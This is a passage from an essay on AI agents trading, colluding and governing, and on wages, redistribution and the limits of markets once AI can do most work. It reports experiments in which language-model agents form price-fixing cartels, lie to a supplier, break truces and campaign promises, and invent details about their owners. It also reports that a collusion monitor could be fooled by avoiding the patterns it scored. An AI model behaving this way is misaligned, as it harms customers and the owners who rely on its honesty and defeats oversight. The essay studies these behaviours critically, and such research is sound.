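Project Deal, the trial in which agents traded employees' belongings, also tested whether a better agent gets its owner better deals. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged only the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, and they didn't learn which of the four markets counted until they had answered a survey about all of them.

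In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item across the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly 12 or 13 per cent of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

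These estimates are imperfect measures of haggling skill because agents chose which deals to pursue. Owners of Opus agents did better, but some of the gap may have come from their agents being better at finding promising buyers.

People with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Krier's hope that people would quickly leave agents that serve them badly therefore seems optimistic.

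Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed, so the question remains open.

Agents also knew very little about the people they represented, since the interviews beforehand lasted less than ten minutes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, and another invented a story about moving into a new home. Participants were still broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. Anthropic did not work out the best set of trades among the more than 500 items on offer, so the trial can't show how many worthwhile deals the agents missed.

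### Dividing a market

Agents that find good deals for their owners may also learn to avoid competing with one another. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs learning by trial and error could settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating. Economists call such behaviour collusion, whether it is openly agreed or tacit.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules could prevent collusion between sellers based on language models. The experiment used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms sell the same two goods, and each can make one of them more cheaply than its rival can.

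Lin and colleagues, whose earlier work the experiment was designed to repeat, give figures for such a market. The price of each good is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit the firms produce in total. Each good costs one firm $40 a unit to make and the other $50. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given its rival's, the lower-cost producer of each good makes about 47 units, the other makes about 27 and the price is about $63. If each firm instead makes only the good it can produce at lower cost, its most profitable choice is to make 60 units and sell them at $70. Each firm's profit then rises from about $1,444 to $1,800 a round, at the buyers' expense.

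Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three arrangements. The first had no rules about collusion, and the second added a written ban to the agents' instructions. In the third, software monitored the market for signs of collusion and penalised firms. Penalties began with a warning, rose to fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit (at least $200), and could end in suspension from the market. Firms could also earn back their good standing. The sellers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model or of different models. Each arrangement had 90 runs.

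| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and GPT-5 Mini's average score was worse with the ban than without it. Penalties lowered the average score for all six pairings. Enforcing them took 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only 9 of the 90 runs had none of these.

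The reasoning behind the penalties does not require agents to care about the rules. Let *p* be the chance that the software catches a firm, *S* the expected penalty if it does, and *G* the firm's gain from colluding. A firm that cares only about profit has no reason to collude if

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*.

In the example, colluding earns each firm about an extra $356 a round. If the software catches it half the time, the penalty has to be at least $712 to offset that gain. If a written ban carries no penalty, *S* is zero, so the ban can work only if the agent obeys it for some other reason.

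Some of the improvement may have come from clearer advice rather than the fines, because firms under enforcement also received a notice every round telling them whether they were under review and how to recover. The software also looked for some of the same patterns the researchers used to score collusion, so a firm could lower its score by avoiding those patterns, even if buyers didn't benefit.

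The score measures how far firms have divided the market, which is not quite the same as how much they harm buyers. In the earlier experiment, Lin and colleagues found that one firm often made about 80 units of a good and the other about 5. The price formula above then gives $57.50, which is less than the $63 buyers would pay if both firms competed as the theory predicts. Two firms can therefore score as highly collusive while producing too much to profit from dividing the market. The enforcement experiment is good evidence that enforcement changes how agents behave, but weaker evidence of how much that change benefits customers.

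### Cartels and broken truces

Agents have also fixed prices more openly. Vending-Bench, a simulation run by Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending-machine business. The model negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, but it is scored only on its final bank balance, according to TechFeed. In the "Arena" version, agents with machines at the same location compete for customers and can email, trade with and pay one another. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in this version.

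Behaviour has not steadily improved in later models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed no sign of their deceptive behaviour, but also earned less. Claude Fable 5 returned to the old tactics. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In other business simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. An owner who cares only about profit might well prefer the less honest model, so competition between agents will not necessarily favour good behaviour.

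A July 2026 round of a simulated vending competition put Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

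Customers benefit when agents break their truces, because prices fall. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 finished with an average balance of about $11,182 when it ran its business alone, but only about $7,000 in the Arena round. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ, but it suggests that the attempts at collusion did not protect the agents from competition.

The results are much less encouraging for anyone who hopes that agents will keep their promises without a court. No court would enforce an agreement to fix prices, so the agents' only reason to keep one was the prospect of future dealings. They often broke their agreements anyway, even with only three sellers who could see one another's prices and had a simulated year of business ahead of them.

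The test may exaggerate how badly agents would behave elsewhere, because it puts them under heavy pressure to win. *Andon Labs*, an online profile of the company, quotes instructions for an Arena test of Claude Mythos Preview that threatened to shut down agents that earned too little. The same model might behave better in a shop where it had ordinary goals and answered to a manager. But many businesses are also under pressure to make money, so the test has some relevance to them.

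### Keeping trade going among cheats

Anthropic reports that agents already work well together on problems that divide neatly into parts, but have trouble when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A society governed by exchange would consist largely of such peers.

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, studied how well a market of this kind holds up when agents can cheat. Their simulation had 18 agents based on DeepSeek-V3, instructed to pursue only their own interest. Each agent could make one of three goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods, so it had to trade. But in any trade it could take the other agent's goods and deliver nothing. Goods spoiled quickly, so agents could not protect themselves by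 hoarding.

Ng and Shen compared eight markets in which the agents could talk to one another. One had no further rules, and the other seven each added one arrangement. After 50 rounds, they introduced 4 "trolls", programs that cheated in every trade. They increased the number to 8 after 100 rounds and to 16 after 150, when trolls made up nearly half the traders. The table shows the average points the other traders gained over 200 rounds.

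| Arrangement | How it works | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Agents can hand a trade to a neutral program | 1,556 |
| Choosing partners | Agents can cut links with cheats and seek new partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Software warns, fines and suspends suspicious traders | 1,288 |
| Talk only | No further rules | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents can sign deals with a 6-point penalty for breach | 1,130 |
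| Reputation | Everyone sees a trust score for each trader | 1,105 |
| Court | Victims can pay to file a complaint | 852 |
| Private punishment | Agents can pay 1 point to cost another agent 3 | 685 |

Mediation did best, with gains 29 per cent higher than with talk alone. If both sides handed a trade to the mediator, it carried out the exchange and neither could cheat. Agents used it for 58 per cent of their trades, and nobody cheated in the rest, perhaps because a trader who refused mediation would have looked suspicious. Mediation was free and took one step, while contracts took several. Agents broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due, and the market with contracts had less than a quarter as many trades as the market with talk alone.

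In Ng and Shen's simulation, ordinary traders kept making gains with talk alone and no formal rules, even when nearly half the market consisted of trolls. This runs against the view they begin from, that self-interested agents tend to cheat until trade collapses. A defender of voluntary exchange could fairly cite this result, along with the poor results for the court and for private punishment.

However, the ranking was almost the same in the first 50 rounds, before any trolls had arrived. Private punishment already had the lowest gains and mediation the highest. The comparison therefore mainly shows how each arrangement affected ordinary trade, and is much weaker evidence of how well it withstood cheats.

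Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with cleverer trolls, also based on DeepSeek-V3, whose instructions they improved over six versions. The most effective trolls sent misleading messages that were hard to disprove. They would mention a real trade that anyone could check, then add an unverifiable claim that the partner was saving its best offers for somebody else. They also flooded the market with tempting offers they never meant to honour. Trade between honest agents fell by 28.5 per cent in the first 50 rounds of the attack. Over the whole run, honest agents gained 13.3 per cent less than they had with the simple trolls, but the market did not collapse.

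Ng and Shen conclude that cheats can weaken mediation but not make it fail. That may be right, but they ran each version only once. Honest agents gained 14 per cent more with the first version of the cleverer trolls than with the simple trolls. Ng and Shen suggest that this first version was clumsy at sabotage and accidentally provided useful trade, but if chance alone can move the result by that much, it could also explain much of the 13.3 per cent loss. They also tested the attack only on mediation, so we don't know how it would affect the other arrangements.

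The mediator was part of the simulation's software. It could not be bribed, break down or favour particular traders, and it had complete control over the goods in any trade it handled. Like the capability systems that Miller and Drexler described, it made cheating impossible instead of punishing it. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about trade in water and other physical goods, which software can't fully control.

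### Loans, votes and scarce work

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether economic relations would arise among agents that nobody had told to trade. They ran 24 small worlds, each with six identical agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus a small amount for each call to its model. An agent that ran out of energy dropped out permanently, so it could last only about 12 days without earning or receiving more. There were three cybersecurity puzzles each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and an agent assigned a puzzle earned its units by solving it. Agents could also talk, hold elections and send one another energy.

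In a separate world without any puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages but no energy. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, where there was work to do, agents made 86 transfers totalling 135 units, about a seventh of the 944 units that their work produced. Of the 34 transfers to agents without enough energy for the next day's charge, 32 covered the shortfall. In two of the 12 worlds, the agents sent one another no energy.

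Some of the transfers were loans. Zhang and Shang count 20 across all the worlds, including only cases where the agents had talked about a debt and energy flowed back within a day. The count shows that agents sometimes lent and repaid energy without instructions to do so. Because it leaves out borrowers who never repaid, it doesn't measure how often agents defaulted.

The main comparison was between six worlds where the agents elected a leader who decided who got the puzzles and six where they held the same elections but software assigned the puzzles at random. Leaders who assigned the puzzles gave themselves more of the work, and in their worlds inequality in work and energy was higher by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. But puzzles went unassigned on fewer days there, and the longest any agent went without an assignment was a day and a half shorter on average.

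Giving leaders real power also led agents to trade votes for work. In the worlds where leaders controlled the puzzles, agents promised work to possible supporters ten times and traded a vote for an assignment three times. They made no such promises where the leader was a figurehead. One candidate promised a supporter one of the three daily puzzles, won the election and gave all three to others. It later admitted to the supporter that it had broken its promise.

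In four other worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. The agents made only 1 transfer, against 41 in comparable worlds, but they still held 89 contested elections and made 36 promises of work. Competition for control of the work evidently did not depend on the fear of running out of energy.

These worlds were small, and the main result comes from only 12 of them. The experiment compared an elected leader with a lottery and never let agents bid for the puzzles, so it can't show whether a market would have shared out the work better than either. But the results suggest that if one agent controls something scarce, others may offer it political support as well as goods. A ban on force would not prevent such offers, which could matter a great deal if agents ever voted in the same elections as people.

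### Shopping and governing

Project Vend, Project Deal and *Magentic Marketplace* mainly test whether an agent can handle shopping tasks, such as finding a supplier and agreeing on a price, without embarrassing its owner. Delegates would need these skills before they could settle disputes over noise or smoke, but getting a good price for a used bike doesn't show that they could settle one. No agent in these experiments had to negotiate compensation for a harm like the factory's smoke.

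The other experiments have more to do with governance, because they concern rules, promises and power. Rohit and Imas's agents needed someone to provide an exchange, the sellers in *Institutional AI* ignored a ban that had no penalties, and the vending agents broke agreements that nobody could enforce. Ng and Shen's traders are the main counterexample, since they kept trading without formal rules. But the software prevented them from stealing goods outside a trade or altering their own scores. Agents that have broken into outside companies' computers might tamper with such software if they could reach it.

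Most of this evidence comes from very small simulations. *Institutional AI* had two sellers, Zhang and Shang's worlds had six agents each, and Ng and Shen's market had at most 34 traders. The models are also out of date. Project Deal used Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic had released Opus 5 by July 2026. Newer agents may already be better at finding matches than those in the barter experiment, and they may also be better at keeping a cartel together.

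## Unequal bargaining power and what money should not decide

The traders in these experiments all started with something useful, such as a snowboard, a good they could make or 38 units of energy. Many people might have very little to offer once machines can do their jobs better and more cheaply. People can always gain from trade, however capable the machines become, as defenders of markets often point out, but a person can gain from every trade and still earn too little to live on.

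### What an hour of work would earn

Suppose an economy has only two goods, A and B, which an AI and a person can both make.

| | A made in an hour | B made in an hour | A given up to make one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is far better at making both goods, but the person gives up less A for each B she makes. Economists call this a comparative advantage in B. If she needs A, she can make 1 in an hour, or she can spend the hour making 2 B and sell them to the AI for 0.8 A each, which gets her 1.6 A. The AI gains too, because it would have to give up 2 A to make the 2 B itself.

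However, the AI will never pay more than 1 A for a B, so she can't earn more than 2 A an hour. Suppose the land and energy that keep her alive would earn 5 A an hour in other uses, such as running more AIs. Their owner has no reason to charge her less. She is then at least 3 A short for every hour she works, although trade has doubled what she can earn.

Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives the optimistic case. Suppose some computing power could produce $1,000 of value in a medical appointment or $2,000 in engineering, while a human doctor would produce $200 in the appointment. The computing power is more valuable in engineering, so it makes sense to hire the human doctor for the appointment. In a very rich society, she might be well paid. Similarly, if the AI in the table learned to make 5,000 A an hour but still only 1,000 B, it would trade up to 5 A for a B,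 and the person could earn up to 10 A.

Comparative advantage protects people only if the number of AIs is limited by something people don't need, such as chips. If the limit is land or energy, people have to bid against AIs for what keeps them alive. Noahpinion compares this to horses, which still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but lost out because city land and human labour had more profitable uses than keeping them. People have competed with one another in a similar way. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short.

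Restrepo (2025) finds in *We Won't be Missed* that once machines can do all work and computing power is abundant, nobody's wage can exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Machines would do at least some of every essential kind of work, because the economy could not keep growing if one kind depended on a fixed number of people. In the same way, an AI that made both goods in the table would fix the price of B at 1 A.

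Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before, though their share of total income would fall towards zero. If they earned less, some could do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing what they used to. But he notes that this argument fails if other resources are scarce, because people in the zone would still compete with the AI economy for land and energy.

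Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* shows how a fixed supply of land can lower wages. "AGI" here means artificial general intelligence, a technology able to replace people in every job. Let output be

*T* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*,

where *T* is technology, *L* is labour by people and machines, *K* is capital such as factories, *W* is land, and *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. Suppose *a* and *b* are each 0.4 and *c* is 0.2. If labour and capital both grow a hundredfold and land stays the same, the wage falls to about 40 per cent of its old level, unless technology becomes 2.5 times as productive.

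Epoch AI thinks technology might well outpace this effect for many years, but not forever, because innovation has physical limits. It guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The argument for this risk doesn't rest on a misunderstanding of comparative advantage.

### Owning more than one's labour

Low wages would be fatal only to people who had nothing else to live on. If the person in the example owned the land and energy that support her, she could keep using them however much others would pay for them. If she owned twice as much, she could rent out half for 5 A an hour. Landowners would gain from the same rise in prices that ruins tenants. Restrepo points out that the total income from wages and land would still rise, but this doesn't help anyone who owns no land.

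Redistribution could keep her alive, and the tax needed might be very small. She is 3 A short each hour and the AI makes 1,000 A, so a tax of 0.3 per cent on its output would cover the shortfall. If there were 100 people like her for every AI, the tax would have to be 30 per cent. Restrepo mentions two ways of sharing the gains, a universal income and treating computing power as a public resource.

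Such a tax is hard to reconcile with a strict ban on coercion. The AI's owner pays because the state will otherwise seize his money, which is coercion under the working definition if he has a right to all of it. Someone who agrees with Hale that property depends on law could reply that the owner never had a right to the taxed part. But then the ban would no longer limit what a government may tax.

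Another solution is to give people shares in resources that nobody owns yet, as Peterson and her colleagues would do in space. This takes nothing from anyone, but it does not apply to the land, chips and power stations that already have owners. Someone in debt may also sell her shares in the first year and leave her children with nothing, and preventing that would mean forbidding a voluntary trade. Charity would be compatible with the strictest ban, but nobody would have a right to it.

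The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl have proposed a tax that works more like a market. Dagan (2019) explains in *Why Markets?* that everyone would name a price for each thing they own, pay tax on that price and have to sell to anyone who offered it. Most of the income from capital would go to the public. Suppose the tax is 2 per cent and a family values its home at $300,000, so it pays $6,000 a year. If a data centre operator would pay $2 million for the site, the family could keep its home only by naming a higher price and paying over $40,000 a year in tax. The land goes to its most profitable use and the public gets the tax, but the family loses its right to refuse a sale. Dagan thinks markets should ultimately serve people's autonomy rather than their welfare, and he rejects some of Posner and Weyl's ideas even if they would make people better off.

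### If institutions no longer need people

People who lived on transfers would depend on whoever controlled the payments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, so firms need people as workers and customers. Governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order.

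All these reasons become weaker if machines do the work, fund the state and guard it. Competition could bring this about without any machine rebelling. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human soldiers may fall behind its rivals.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the more extreme one, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities, although entertainment may be almost free. Redistribution would help, but it would also make people depend on the state for their income, and a government that no longer relied on their taxes could threaten to stop paying them.

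Goldstein and Salib reply that if AI displaced most workers, most of the electorate, rather than a small minority, would demand redistribution to avoid starving. Transfers would also give people money to spend, so they would remain the main customers and the economy would still produce what they wanted, even if machines did nearly all the work. Redistribution could also spread the ownership of AI, so that the state depended on more of its citizens. They cite Norway, which has great oil wealth but still answers to its voters.

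The point about customers is a good answer to the fear that an automated economy must stop serving people. But it holds only if the state keeps making the transfers, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Norway is not a close comparison, because people still do its work and staff its police. Transfers and shared ownership are probably more likely to last if people secure them while workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders.

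The economic arguments on both sides are also open to doubt. Goldstein and Salib accept that comparative advantage stops protecting wages when AIs need the same scarce inputs that keep people alive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted.

### Measuring claims in dollars

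Even if everyone has enough to live on, a market gives more weight to what richer people want. Suppose two families would each give up a tenth of their spare income to keep trucks off their street. One has $300 a month to spare and the other has $30,000, so they would bid $30 and $3,000, and the market would give the second family's wish a hundred times as much weight.

Faithful AI delegates would report these bids accurately but would not make them fairer. If the richer family could also afford a stronger agent, it would get better terms too, as people with stronger agents did in Project Deal.

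Few people mind that a richer buyer can outbid a poorer one for a used bike. It matters more if bargaining replaces a water authority or a planning board, because people who now have equal votes would then have to bargain with very unequal budgets.

Posner and Weyl's quadratic voting measures how much people care about a decision without using their money. Dagan explains that everyone gets an equal budget of "voice credits", which they can save for the decisions that matter most to them. Casting one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100. Suppose 10,000 residents of a town mildly favour building a truck depot next to a district whose 2,000 residents dread it. The district would lose an ordinary vote by 10,000 to 2,000. If each supporter casts one vote and each opponent uses 100 credits to cast ten, the district wins by 20,000 to 10,000. The losing side still has to accept the result,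 as in any vote.

### Votes, verdicts and kidneys

Some philosophers think there are things that money should not buy even if everyone is equally rich. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Michael Sandel distinguishes two objections to a sale. One is that the seller may agree only because she is desperate. The other is that putting a price on something can corrupt it. A vote, for example, is supposed to express a citizen's judgement about what is good for everyone, and it stops doing that if she sells it.

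Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that we should value different things in different ways. She thinks citizens should settle shared questions by giving one another reasons, whereas in a market people who dislike an offer can leave without explaining themselves. Debra Satz, in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), focuses more on the conditions of a sale than on what the sale means. She asks whether the parties understand what they are doing, whether one of them is desperate, and whether the trade seriously harms them or undermines people's standing as equals. If a man sells a kidney because he has no other way to pay a debt, the sale may be objectionable on several of these grounds.

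Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reply in *Markets Without Limits* (2016) that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money, so a man who may give his kidney to a stranger may also sell it. They think the meaning people attach to paying for a gift or a service is largely a matter of custom, which differs between societies. Stopping the sale would also leave the man with his debt.

Their principle works well for the case of judges. A judge may not give a friend a favourable verdict for free, so she may not sell one either, and we don't need a theory of corruption to explain why the sale is wrong.

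Votes are a harder case, because a citizen may vote for whatever a friend suggests. Suppose a town of 1,000 voters pays each of them $5,000 a year from a tax on AI, and the owner of the AI systems offers $20 a vote to abolish the payments. Each voter can reasonably think that her own vote won't decide the result, so she may as well take the $20. The owner needs 501 votes, which cost him $10,020, and the town loses $5 million a year. Brennan and Jaworski could reply that voting for a harmful policy is wrong even without a bribe, but hardly anyone would have voted to abolish the payments without one. People who depended on transfers would therefore have a strong reason to ban the sale of votes, whether or not money corrupts voting.

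### A dangerous plant

Suppose a chemical company's agent needs a site for a plant that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of exploding and killing everyone nearby. It approaches two districts of 1,000 households each. Households in the rich district ask for $30,000 a year each. Those in the poor district, where a typical household earns $20,000, will accept $3,000. The agent chooses the poor district and saves $27 million a year. It has not lied to or threatened anybody, and the families can now mend their roofs and see a doctor.

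Sandel discusses a Swiss case that counts less against the payment than it might seem to. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed people living near a proposed site for nuclear waste. About half said they would accept it. When the economists added an offer of yearly compensation, support fell to about a quarter. Sandel thinks the money made accepting the site look like taking a bribe rather than doing a civic duty. But the Swiss were considering whether to bear their share of a national burden. The poor district has no such duty to the chemical company, which chose it because it was cheap, so there is less sense of duty for the money to corrupt.

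Anderson's and Satz's worries fit this case better. The $3,000 may reflect how badly the families need money more than how much they value their lives. The company's agent may also understand the danger far better than they do.

Brennan and Jaworski could reply that if the district may accept the plant for free, as many Swiss were willing to accept nuclear waste, it may also accept the plant for $3,000, and that banning the deal would not mend any roofs. This is a serious argument on behalf of adults who understand the risk and agree to it. But those adults can't give away their neighbours' safety for free, so by the same principle they can't sell it. If 900 households accept and 100 refuse, the company has no agreement with the 100, or with the district's children, who are too young to consent.

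If everyone who could consent did so, the remaining problem would be the price. The law could require the company to pay what a district with an average income would ask, say $12,000 per household. The company would then have no reason to look for poor people. But if the plant were worth only $8,000 per household to the company, the company would not build it, and each poor family would lose a payment it wanted.

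It would be better to make sure first that every district had doctors and sound housing. If people there still accepted $8,000 a year, it would be much harder to say they had sold their safety out of desperation. But somebody has to pay for the doctors and houses, and a strict ban on coercion forbids taxing unwilling owners to do so. Without another source of money, the district would have to either accept the plant or live with leaking roofs.
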